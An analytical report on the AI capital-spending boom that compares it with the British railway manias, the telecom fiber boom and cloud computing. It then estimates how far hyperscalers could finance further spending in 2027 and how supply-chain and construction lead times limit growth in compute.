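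Supporters of the railways made a similar argument about overhang. Britain had spent more than £100 million a year fighting Napoleon, when it was poorer, so they thought it could afford a similar sum for a transport network. They were roughly right about that, but they overestimated what the railways would earn. Between 1845 and 1848 the length of line in service more than doubled while revenue rose by 61%, so revenue per mile fell by more than a quarter. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned railway shares, originally priced at £50, that had once traded at £120 but were worth £20 by the end of 1849.

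Odlyzko argues that investors could have foreseen this from public traffic data. They ignored the critics partly because critics had been wrong about an earlier boom, in which railway investment grew tenfold between 1834 and 1839, to 2% of output. *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) finds that this earlier mania was wildly speculative but still made money for investors. The much larger boom of the 1840s was therefore partly a response to good results. Epoch AI expects AI investors to wait for evidence, but investors who do so can still multiply their spending several times once the evidence looks good.

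### American telecom and the unused fiber

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service in the United States to more competition as the internet was spreading. *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* (2026), part of the World Bank's yearly development report, finds that publicly traded telecom companies raised capital investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Much of the money went into fiber-optic cable.

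Many of these plans relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. That was briefly true in the mid-1990s, but by the end of the decade traffic was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic by about 2,000 and the second by eight. The World Bank paper draws a close parallel with OpenAI's old figure of compute doubling every 3.4 months, which the paper describes as growth in demand. But that trend covered only the largest training runs, and it ended long ago.

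Equipment makers kept the telecom boom going by lending their customers the money to buy equipment. Lucent, one of the largest, agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young company that offered wireless connections to offices. Such loans raised Lucent's sales immediately, but Lucent could lose the money if its customers failed. Winstar filed for bankruptcy in April 2001.

Capacity grew faster than traffic, and long-distance carriers cut their prices to win customers. According to the Richmond Fed, many then earned too little to cover their operating costs and repay the debt from building their networks. The Deseret News reported in June 2001 that 95% of fiber-optic lines were idle, and according to a World Bank publication, 2.7% were in use in 2002. These figures exaggerate how much money the companies wasted. Digging a trench costs far more than the fiber that goes in it, so builders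 laid many spare strands at once.

Investment fell back to $49 billion in 2002, a drop of 60% in two years. Twenty-three telecom companies went bankrupt, including WorldCom, whose bankruptcy was then the largest in American history. Noam (2006) puts the industry's accumulated debt at more than $1 trillion worldwide and the fall in its share values at $4 trillion.

### Cloud computing, paid for from profits

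The cloud boom was slower and ended without a crash. According to their annual reports, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta) together invested roughly $7 billion in 2010 and $69 billion in 2019. Their investment grew by an average of about 28% a year, and by about 60% in 2018, the fastest year. By 2022 the four were spending $150 billion a year, according to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). That sum includes Amazon's warehouses and some early spending on AI.

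These companies could pay for the expansion themselves. In 2019, they generated about $180 billion of cash before investment, and capital spending took less than 40% of it. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) finds that they carried much less debt than other American firms. When demand grew more slowly than expected, no lender could force them to sell assets, and they held spending flat for a year, as in 2023. AI spending has since grown faster than their cash flow, so this protection is getting weaker.

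### Whether AI is the largest or the fastest boom

The table compares the booms. The telecom growth rates are averages for 1995 to 2000, so telecom grew faster than that in its best year. The cloud row covers the four companies above, and the AI row uses Vanguard's totals for the hyperscalers.

| Boom | Yearly investment, start to peak | Peak share of output | Fastest one-year growth | Fastest three-year growth | Years to peak | What followed |
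|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1834–39 | £1 million to £11 million | 2.0% | 106% | 6.7-fold | 5 | Down 56% in four years |
| British railways, 1844–47 | £5 million to £44 million | 7.3% | 162% | 8.8-fold | 3 | Down 70% in three years |
| US telecom, 1995–2000 | $47 billion to $121 billion | 1.2% | 21% (average) | 1.8-fold (average) | 5 | Down 60% in two years |
| Cloud, 2010–22 | $7 billion to $150 billion | 0.6% | 60% | 2.7-fold | 12 | Flat for a year, then the AI boom |
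| AI, 2023–26 | $154 billion to $777 billion | 2.4% | 87% | 5.0-fold | 3 so far | Not yet known |

AI is the largest of these booms in dollars. As a share of output, it has reached about twice the telecom peak and a third of the railway peak. The gap with the railways is wider if we add up spending over several years. British railway investment from 1845 to 1850 came to about 27% of one year's output, whereas hyperscalers' spending from 2023 to 2026 comes to about 5%. (Odlyzko elsewhere gives 15% to 20% for the mania, which fits its three heaviest years.) The five companies that Wachter and Wachter follow account for 14% of American private fixed investment in 2026, a smaller share than railways had in 1844, before their boom had really begun.

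Railway investment also grew faster than AI investment. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (Slok, 2026) measures speed by how quickly spending rises as a share of output. Analysts' forecasts for 2025 to 2027 imply that AI spending will rise by about 0.85 percentage points a year, compared with 0.5 for American housing at its fastest and 0.15 for telecom. By the same measure, British railway investment rose by 2.7 points in 1846 alone. AI is the fastest of the modern booms Slok compares, though higher memory prices account for part of its growth in 2026.

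A boom that starts from almost nothing can look enormous when investment is graphed as a multiple of its starting level, and still be a small part of the economy. Semafor's *AI spending boom could end in global bust, report says* (2026) describes AI as dwarfing the railways and the internet. It summarizes *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. The BIS graph of past booms shows investment as a multiple of its level before each boom.

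The shares of output are uncertain. The AI figure counts worldwide spending, and Klein's figures for the United States alone suggest an increase of only about 1.2% of output. Estimates of the telecom peak run from about 1% to 1.5%, depending on which companies and equipment they include. Estimates for American railroads vary more. The analyst Paul Kedrosky, cited in Advisor Perspectives (2025), puts railroad spending at 6% of output, whereas the World Bank puts it at about 2% in the 1860s. If Kedrosky is right, the American railway boom was also much larger than the AI boom so far.

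Official statistics also make it hard to compare growth rates. *Seeing Double* (O'Trakoun, 2025) found that investment in AI-related equipment and software after ChatGPT grew about as fast as investment in communications equipment after 1995. But the AI category includes nearly all business computers and software, most of which have little to do with AI. Construction gives a cleaner comparison. After inflation, spending on data center buildings almost tripled in the ten quarters to mid-2025, while spending on telecom buildings rose by only 8% in the first ten quarters of the telecom boom.

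### How much further private investors could go

During the railway mania, British railway investment rose from 2.4% of output to a peak of 7.3% in two years. The same share of American output would be about $2.3 trillion a year, three times what the hyperscalers are spending on AI in 2026. A further threefold rise by 2028 would therefore have a precedent that involved neither a war nor a government project. A tenfold rise would take AI investment to about 24% of output, which has no such precedent.

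The railway precedent is a single case, and conditions in Britain were unusual. British savers were numerous and had few other shares to buy, and paying in installments let them commit money they did not have. Railways also needed mostly iron, land and manual labor, so builders could expand by hiring more workers, whereas AI companies need advanced chips from a handful of factories.

AI companies do have a rough equivalent of the unpaid calls, because they sign data center leases years before they make the first payment. Wachter and Wachter report that Microsoft's leases that had not yet begun grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. If AI revenue disappoints, some of these payments will still come due, as the calls did in 1847.

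High investment is also weak evidence that the returns will come. Wachter and Wachter infer what companies must expect from their AI budgets. If firms invest only where they at least break even, the spending planned for 2027 implies that productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold. The same reasoning in 1847 would have implied excellent returns on British railways. The method estimates what would justify the spending but doesn't test whether investors have judged correctly.

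### How the booms ended

The BIS lists four investment booms that followed real technological breakthroughs: canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. In each, investors put in more than commercial returns could justify, then cut back, and a recession followed. The list does not show how often booms end this way, because it leaves out the cloud boom, which ended quietly, and the railway boom of the 1830s, which paid its investors well.

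Rivalry makes overspending more likely. *The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS working paper, models firms that compete for a few dominant positions. Each firm counts the customers it might win but ignores what its rivals lose, so together they invest about 50% more than would be best for society. This result depends on the assumption that most revenue goes to a few winners. In the model, larger booms lead to deeper busts, and borrowing to commit early makes a bust more likely.

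If AI investment fell by 60% in two years, as telecom investment did, the hyperscalers' spending would drop from $777 billion to about $310 billion. That would still be more than they spent in 2024, but many suppliers have built their business around the higher figure. Aldasoro and colleagues find that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended, and that the slowdown was greatest after the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to output.

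A cut in spending would not immediately reduce the compute that labs can use, because the chips would still exist. Owners short of cash might sell or rent them cheaply. The BIS working paper predicts such fire sales because AI hardware has few other uses. A lab or government that still had money could then carry out a very large training run for less than it would cost today, so the largest run could grow even as total AI spending fell.

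### Track, fiber and chips

Railways and fiber stayed useful long enough for demand to catch up. In Odlyzko's figures, British railway revenue per mile returned to its 1845 level in 1856. Most of the original investors had lost money by then, but the country had a railway network. The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets* notes that much of the track, tunnels and bridges built during the mania still carries passengers. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* says that networks eventually used all the unlit fiber left from the telecom boom.

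Chips last about four to six years, so their owners cannot wait long for customers. Aldasoro and colleagues use a rule of thumb that computing equipment makes up three-quarters of the cost of a data center and the building one-quarter. Suppose a company spends $100 billion on data centers and the customers arrive five years late. The buildings and power connections, worth perhaps $25 billion, are still useful, but the $75 billion of equipment is close to the end of its life. If chips keep improving by 30% a year, a competitor could by then buy the same computing speed for about $20 billion. Being five years early is therefore much more expensive with chips than with a railway, because a competitor who builds a railway later would still have to dig the same tunnels.

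Because AI chips have short lives, a glut of them would clear sooner than a glut of fiber. If owners had twice the capacity that customers wanted and stopped buying, the surplus would wear out in a little over four years, assuming that chips last five years and that most are new, as they are now. The same surplus of fiber, with a life of 25 years, would take about 20 years to wear out, so only growing demand could clear it sooner. AI spending might therefore recover from a bust faster than telecom spending did, as long as customers still wanted AI.

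## How much company balance sheets and capital markets can carry

The largest AI spenders have paid for most of their data centers from their own earnings, but by late 2026 those earnings barely covered the cost. By Fitzgerald's tally, the combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. More than half of the fall came in the last three months, when only Microsoft had positive free cash flow.

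A company that runs short of cash can sell bonds, lease data centers that someone else builds, borrow from private lenders or sell new shares. Companies tend to use these sources in roughly that order. Bonds are cheap for a firm with a strong credit rating, while selling new shares gives away part of all future profits.

### Cash from operations

The four companies invested more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and probably about $125 billion in the three months before that. Adding their free cash flow gives close to $700 billion of cash from operations over the year. (The true figure is a little lower, because this measure of capex includes leased equipment that companies pay for later.)

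This income is still growing. In the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion, and revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to 罗 (2026), in *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期*. Together, the two services' annualized revenue was about $105 billion higher than a year earlier. Amazon expects its cloud division to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028 and told analysts it could fund its plans.

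Spending is growing faster still. The Bank of England's December 2025 *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending would exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the hyperscalers. Ten months later, Bloomberg's analysts expected hyperscalers and smaller cloud firms to spend almost $4.5 trillion in three years.

Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, expects hyperscalers' free cash flow to bottom out at about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Brill manages bond funds at Invesco that may own these companies' debt. In the forecast, earnings grow about 30% a year while capex growth slows. If companies instead raised capex further in response to a breakthrough, nearly all of the increase would have to come from outside financing. Canceling share buybacks would help only a little,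 since a company with no free cash flow already pays for them out of savings or debt.

### Bonds

The five largest hyperscalers, including Oracle, sold about $35 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and $93 billion in 2025, according to Chief Investment Officer's *How AI Debt Issuance Is Reshaping the Corporate Bond Market*. For 2026, Brill counts about $99 billion from Amazon, $80 billion from Alphabet, and $25 billion each from Meta and Oracle. Microsoft has sold none. Amazon has already borrowed about as much in one year as Cotra's low guess for how much a technology company could borrow to build a transformative model.

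Hyperscalers and data center developers had sold almost $368 billion of bonds by late October, more than six times as much as a year earlier. *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (董, 2026) attributes a third of the growth in worldwide bond sales to them. Amazon is now the world's fourth-largest bond issuer, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy.

Other totals are higher because they count more kinds of debt. The Federal Reserve's figure for debt sold in 2026 to pay for advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October. According to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026), the Fed includes some bonds sold privately to large institutions but leaves out other private placements.

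One limit on bonds is the borrower's credit rating, which depends largely on how its debt compares with its earnings. Hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024, but their yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA) have grown by $323 billion. A company that borrows little more than a dollar for each extra dollar of yearly earnings can easily repay its debt, provided the earnings last.

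The other limit is how much AI debt bond buyers want to hold. Many funds cap their holdings from any one company or industry. Advanced computing accounted for less than 6% of the investment-grade bonds that nonfinancial companies sold in 2023, and for about 31% in 2026. Using a narrower measure, the Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, or around 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That implies a total market of about $3.8 trillion a year.

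### Leases, ventures and purchase commitments

A company can also get a data center without borrowing the money itself. Meta is providing about $8 billion, or 20%, of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and its partners are providing the rest. Meta will rent the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. In deals like this, the builders can borrow cheaply because a financially strong company has promised to pay rent.

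Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet begun. They also have more than $2 trillion of guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a buyer must pay even if it doesn't use what it ordered.

Alphabet alone disclosed $924 billion of purchase commitments for equipment, inventory and energy as of the end of September. These commitments span several years and total more than four and a half times its planned capex for 2026. Alphabet had another $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not yet begun.

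Much of the $924 billion will appear in Alphabet's capex as suppliers deliver, so adding it all to capex forecasts would count that part twice. The commitments make it harder for Alphabet to cut spending if AI revenue disappoints. Leases also reduce how much a company can borrow, because rating agencies treat them much like debt.

### What the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England found

Both central banks examined AI financing in their November 2026 financial stability reports. The table collects their main figures.

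| Central bank | Measure | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Debt sold for advanced computing in 2026, to October | over $680 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Public debt outstanding for advanced computing | over $1.1 trillion |
| Federal Reserve | Debt on the balance sheets of seven technology companies | about $800 billion |
| Federal Reserve | The same companies' future leases, contracts and guarantees | over $3 trillion |
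| Federal Reserve | Exposure of the largest US banks | close to $1 trillion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscaler bonds expected in 2026 | over $305 billion |
| Bank of England | Hyperscalers' total potential exposure | just over $4 trillion |

It is uncertain when the seven companies' debt passes $800 billion. Lichtenberg quotes Michael Barr, a Fed governor, as expecting this by the end of 2026. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that it had already happened by midyear.

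The Bank of England's $4 trillion estimate combines debt with leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). It covers Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). The Fed's figures for the seven companies it covers add up to nearly as much. Neither total is a forecast of losses. The Fed's figure for leases and contracts is the most the companies might have to pay, and it counts payments due many years from now in full.

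### Private credit and banks

Private credit funds lend directly to companies, using money from insurers, pension funds and other investors. The International Monetary Fund estimated the market at about $2.1 trillion worldwide in 2023, including money that investors had promised but funds had not yet lent. At that size, the funds could cover about two years of the industry's present capex, even if they lent to nobody else.

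In March 2026, BIS officials warned that off-balance-sheet deals were making insurers and private credit funds more exposed to hyperscalers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). The Fed finds that life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private debt funds hold the riskier parts of the debt that finances data centers.

Banks lend to many of the same companies and funds. International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026) reports that the Fed considers the banking system sound, but its officials think their data may miss some of the banks' indirect exposure. Barr warned that such opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". If lenders cannot tell which borrowers are in trouble, they may stop lending to all of them, including hyperscalers that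 by then depend on outside money.

### New shares

In November 2026, Anthropic offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the biggest initial public offering ever. The price rose 17% on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, so the offering covered only 5% to 6% of it. The shares fell below the offer price within a week, but Fortune reported that by December 4 they were about 45% above it. At that price, selling another 5% of the company would raise more than $100 billion.

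OpenAI also needs outside money. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost triple that of a year earlier, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.10 for each dollar of revenue. At that rate it would lose about $44 billion a year, and an offering the size of Anthropic's would cover its losses for less than two years.

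OpenAI's growth may also have slowed. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune, but OpenAI says its revenue is growing rapidly. Axios had earlier explained that a widely reported figure of $70 billion counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does when it reports its own revenue.

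AI labs spend much of the money they raise on renting compute, so some of the growth in cloud revenue depends on investors continuing to buy shares in the labs. A fall in share prices would hurt both the labs' fundraising and cloud revenue. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, warned in November that disappointing returns from AI could cause a large fall in share prices.

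### What lenders now ask for

Lenders have become more demanding. In the United States, data center developers now pay yields of up to 7.2% even on investment-grade bonds. In October, investors sold the bonds of CoreWeave, a cloud company with a weaker credit rating, because they worried about its growing debt. The cost of insuring against a default by Meta or Oracle also rose sharply.

John Queen, a bond manager at Capital Group, told *Chief Investment Officer* that some bonds from companies rated AA or A traded as if the issuer were rated BBB, the lowest investment grade, or BB, which is below investment grade. The economist Torsten Slok noted that default insurance on banks had not become more expensive, which suggests that investors are worried specifically about hyperscalers. Brill reports that lenders now prefer completed projects to ones still under construction and want faster repayment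 and more collateral.

Oracle has responded by promising to borrow less. On October 28, its finance chief limited new financing to $20 billion before fiscal 2030, less than Oracle raised from bonds in 2026 alone. Oracle reportedly expects positive free cash flow from the second half of fiscal 2028 and lower capex the year after. Its shares rose by as much as 13%. Investors had worried about its cash flow and its dependence on OpenAI as a customer.

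The rest of the bond market is calm, with investment-grade companies paying on average less than 0.8 percentage points more than the US government to borrow. Higher rates alone may not slow the hyperscalers much. An extra percentage point of interest on $100 billion of bonds costs $1 billion a year. As Queen observes, a company that expects to earn 30% on that money, or $30 billion a year, would still borrow. Developers with thinner margins, who build many of the data centers that hyperscalers rent, have less room to absorb higher rates.

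### Suppliers that finance their customers

Chip designers also help their customers pay. According to EconoTimes' account of the Fed report, they buy shares in smaller AI companies and guarantee the resale value of chips those companies use as collateral.

Suppose a start-up borrows $8 billion to buy $10 billion of chips, and the chip designer guarantees that the chips will still be worth at least $4 billion in three years. If the start-up fails and the chips sell for $2.5 billion, the designer must pay the lender $1.5 billion. Used chips are most likely to sell for so little when demand for AI compute is weak, so the designer would probably have to pay when its own sales were falling. Lucent took the same kind of risk when it lent to telecom companies.

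Buying shares in customers can also make demand look stronger than it is. If a chip designer invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it all on the designer's chips, the designer's sales rise by $10 billion without any outside money. The designer risks less than it seems to, because the chips might cost it only $3 billion to make. But lenders may take the sales as proof of demand and finance more data centers. The Bank of England warns that this circular financing can hide who bears the risk, since the same large firm may be an investor, a customer and a supplier.

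### A ceiling for 2027

The most the five hyperscalers could spend in 2027 is roughly the sum of their cash from operations, the debt they could add while keeping a AA credit rating, and the money they could raise by selling new shares.

The four companies other than Oracle, which is much smaller, generated $700 billion of operating cash in the past year. If AI revenue doubles from $250 billion in 2026 to $500 billion in 2027, and 60% of the increase becomes operating cash, that adds $150 billion. Another $50 billion from other business would bring the total to $900 billion. This matches what investors expect, since analysts' forecast of about $1.1 trillion of capex for 2027 and Brill's forecast of about −$200 billion of free cash flow together imply about $900 billion of operating cash.

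Under S&P's rating criteria, a company with an excellent business can owe up to about twice its EBITDA and keep a AA rating. EBITDA is higher than operating cash because it is measured before taxes and interest. If the difference is $100 billion, the five companies' EBITDA would be $1 trillion and their debt limit $2 trillion. They already owe perhaps $700 billion, based on the Fed's figure minus an allowance for Broadcom and Nvidia. The $1 trillion of future leases would add about $700 billion if the rent is spread over 15 years and discounted at 5%. That leaves room for $600 billion of new debt.

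The estimate includes $250 billion from the companies' sales of new shares, about three times the size of Anthropic's offering. It includes no share sales if AI revenue stalls.

| | AI revenue doubles | AI revenue stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $900 billion | $750 billion |
| Debt limit, at twice EBITDA | $2,000 billion | $1,700 billion |
| Existing debt and signed leases | $1,400 billion | $1,400 billion |
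| Room for new debt | $600 billion | $300 billion |
| New shares | $250 billion | none |
| **Ceiling on spending in 2027** | **$1,750 billion** | **$1,050 billion** |

The spending ceiling is 2.3 times the $777 billion forecast for 2026 if AI revenue doubles, and 1.4 times that forecast if revenue stalls. The lower ceiling is slightly less than analysts already expect the companies to spend.

The gap would widen in 2028, because companies can use their spare borrowing capacity only once. If they borrowed up to the limit in 2027 and earnings then grew by another 30%, the ceiling would rise to about $2 trillion. If AI revenue stayed flat for a second year, the ceiling would fall to about $900 billion.

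Companies could spend more by accepting a lower rating. S&P's criteria allow debt of about three times EBITDA at an A rating, which would raise the first ceiling to $2.75 trillion. But to spend that much, the companies would have to borrow $1.6 trillion in one year, more than 40% of the world's investment-grade corporate bond sales. Demand from bond buyers would probably limit borrowing before the rating did. Even borrowing $600 billion would account for about 16% of the market, twice the hyperscalers' share in 2026.

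After a wake-up, most of the extra money would have to come from shareholders. Shares rise with expected profits, while a bond pays the same interest however valuable AI becomes. If investors came to value the five companies at $20 trillion in total, selling new shares worth 5% of that would raise $1 trillion. The companies' spending ceiling at a AA rating would then be $2.5 trillion, a little over three times their 2026 spending. To spend ten times as much as in 2026, they would have to sell shares worth almost a third of their total value in a single year.

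## How long it takes to turn money into computing power

If AI companies suddenly had ten times as much money, they could not get ten times as many computers within a year. Suppliers would first have to make the chips, assemble the servers, put up the buildings and connect them to power. The lead time runs from the decision to spend until a developer can use the resulting compute. It can be a few days for renting a few hundred chips, or four to five years if someone has to build a new chip factory first.

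### From a chip order to a running server

An AI processor starts on a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds dozens of chips. TSMC, which makes most of the advanced chips, takes roughly three to five months to process each wafer. Epoch AI assumes that another ten weeks pass between the finished wafer and the sale of the finished chip. During those weeks, in a step called advanced packaging, TSMC joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data quickly enough to keep it busy. If every supplier had spare capacity, a buyer would therefore wait five to seven months.

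Buyers in 2026 have waited longer. In May, the investor newsletter LongYield (2026) reported that Nvidia's Blackwell chips took 36 to 52 weeks to arrive and that customers had booked HBM 12 to 15 months ahead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) found that all three large memory makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three.

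Even that money would take time to help, because memory makers don't have enough cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where they make chips. According to Upcurious' *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, the memory maker Micron blames the shortage partly on long construction times and a lack of cleanrooms. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, called cleanrooms the biggest bottleneck in chipmaking for 2026 and 2027 in an interview republished by Longport. Makers can switch existing lines from ordinary memory to HBM, but HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte, so each switch makes memory scarcer for other kinds of computers.

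Packaging was the tightest stage in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC could package about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) forecasts about 130,000 by the end of 2026, a ninefold rise in three years, while Epoch AI estimates closer to 100,000. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* projects that the shortfall will shrink from about 20% to 10% over the year. In July, TSMC's chief executive still called packaging capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

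TSMC's next expansion is smaller in proportion. It would bring capacity to at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027 and to 260,000 by 2028, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). Packaging equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive. A new packaging plant needs three years to reach full output, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026).

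Processor wafers have been easier to get, because most go to phone and computer makers, whom AI companies can outbid. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers took over 90% of the world's HBM and advanced packaging in 2025 but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. As AI chips move to newer processes, a smaller share of wafers is left for AI companies to win from other buyers. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with Patel, puts Nvidia's share of TSMC's 3-nanometer capacity at over 70% by 2027.

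Finished chips go to companies that build servers. Dell sold $16.4 billion of AI servers in the quarter to July 2026 and ended it with $95 billion of unfilled orders, EconoTimes reports. At that pace Dell would need about 17 months to fill them, though its sales are growing and some customers will have asked for later delivery.

The servers then need a building. Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished. During that time, workers fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Companies are getting faster at the last part of this work. Microsoft (2026) told investors that over a year it had cut the time between the delivery of new AI chips and their first use by nearly 50% in its largest regions.

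Power from the grid can take the longest. neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* reports that in 2025 a typical solar, wind or battery project took about five years, a transmission line took about a decade, and gas turbines were backlogged into the early 2030s. A utility in Ohio temporarily stopped connecting new data centers. Developers avoid some of this delay by generating their own power or by building where power is easy to get, such as in Texas.

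| Stage | Delay | Situation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 3–5 months to make | AI companies can still outbid other users |
| Memory | 12–15 months of bookings | Shortage expected through 2027 |
| Packaging | 6–10 weeks, or 7–9 months for new equipment | Shortfall of about 10% by year-end |
| Servers | 17 months of sales in Dell's backlog | Orders far exceed deliveries |
| Fitting out a finished building | About 5 months | Getting faster at Microsoft |
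| New power supply | About 5 years for a typical project (2025) | Many developers generate their own |

These delays overlap, since a company can order chips while builders are still pouring the foundations. The total lead time is therefore close to the length of the slowest stage, which depends on what the company already has. A company with an empty building and a power connection waits for chips, while a newcomer that has secured chips may wait for power.

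### One more year for every tenfold increase

In its 2025 article on lead times, Epoch AI estimated how the wait grows with the size of a developer's investment in compute.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
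| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Most of the rows are based on a few examples. Meta waited six months for an expansion of 10,000 chips. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, took 12 to 18 months to deliver a machine. The chipmaker then had to install it and learn to make chips with few defects. TSMC expected to spend about three years building its Arizona factory, and Epoch AI added time for permits and preparation.

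Between the first row and the last, investment grows 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years. Epoch AI derived a rule from this that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. It then applied the rule to OpenAI, which had over $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025 and was increasing that 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

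A rule of one year per tenfold can produce a five-year delay if each year's growth has to wait for the previous year's. Applied once to the whole increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion, which is less than a hundredfold, the rule would add less than two years. But if the increase happens in successive steps of 2.2-fold, it takes 5.3 of them, and each adds about four months to the lead time. The first step then takes about a year and the last more than two and a half, for a total of about ten years, which leads to 2035.

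If OpenAI instead orders each expansion on the old schedule, without waiting to see how the last one turned out, the trillion-dollar cluster arrives in late 2032. Its lead time is 1.8 years longer than that of the $15 billion cluster, so slower construction alone explains about two of the five years. The rest depends on investors waiting for results before they pay for more.

Epoch AI has doubts about the rule too. It thinks each tenfold increase could plausibly add only four months, rather than the eight it uses in this passage (its main estimate is about a year). In the step-by-step calculation, eight months would put the trillion-dollar cluster in early 2034, and four months in mid-2032. Developers can also apply for permits before they have funding, a government could pay to speed up construction, and robots might one day do some of the building. Epoch AI still expects lead times to grow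 enough to slow the expansion of compute.

The table also ties the wait to one developer's own investment, but in 2026 the wait depends at least as much on what everyone else is buying. When the whole industry has reached the limits of the chip factories, small orders are slow too. A company that wants $100 million of Nvidia chips belongs in the half-year row, but it joins the same queue as the hyperscalers and may wait up to a year.

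### Fast and slow projects

xAI built the first phase of Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, in 122 days in 2024. Epoch AI gives about two years as typical for a project of that scale. The company saved time by moving into an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and by running portable gas turbines while it waited for enough grid power. By February 2025 the site had 200,000 H100-equivalents.

Colossus is good evidence that a determined company can shorten the building and power stages, but it provides little evidence about chip supply. TSMC made one to two million H100s in 2024, so xAI needed only 5% to 10% of a year's supply. A project ten times larger would have needed at least half of it, and faster work in Memphis would not have increased that supply.

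Later sites have also gone up quickly. Epoch AI recorded no computing power at Colossus 2 in early September 2025, 280,000 H100-equivalents in October and 560,000 in April 2026. Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, where the company put some chips in large tents, went from zero in September 2025 to about 760,000 by late May 2026. Once a site has power and a roof, its owner can evidently fill it within months if chips are available.

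Full construction takes longer. Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less. The sites it tracks take from just over one year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Epoch AI starts counting when land clearing or construction becomes visible, so these figures leave out the time a company spends buying land, negotiating for power and applying for permits.

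Growth in the largest sites has not slowed so far, as it should have if lead times were rising steeply. The largest known site had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 1.5 million in November 2026, doubling about every seven months. The sites under construction point to slower growth. If Meta's Hyperion becomes the largest with 3.7 million in January 2028, the doubling time will have risen to about 11 months. That would fit Epoch AI's rule, although another company could still finish a larger site sooner.

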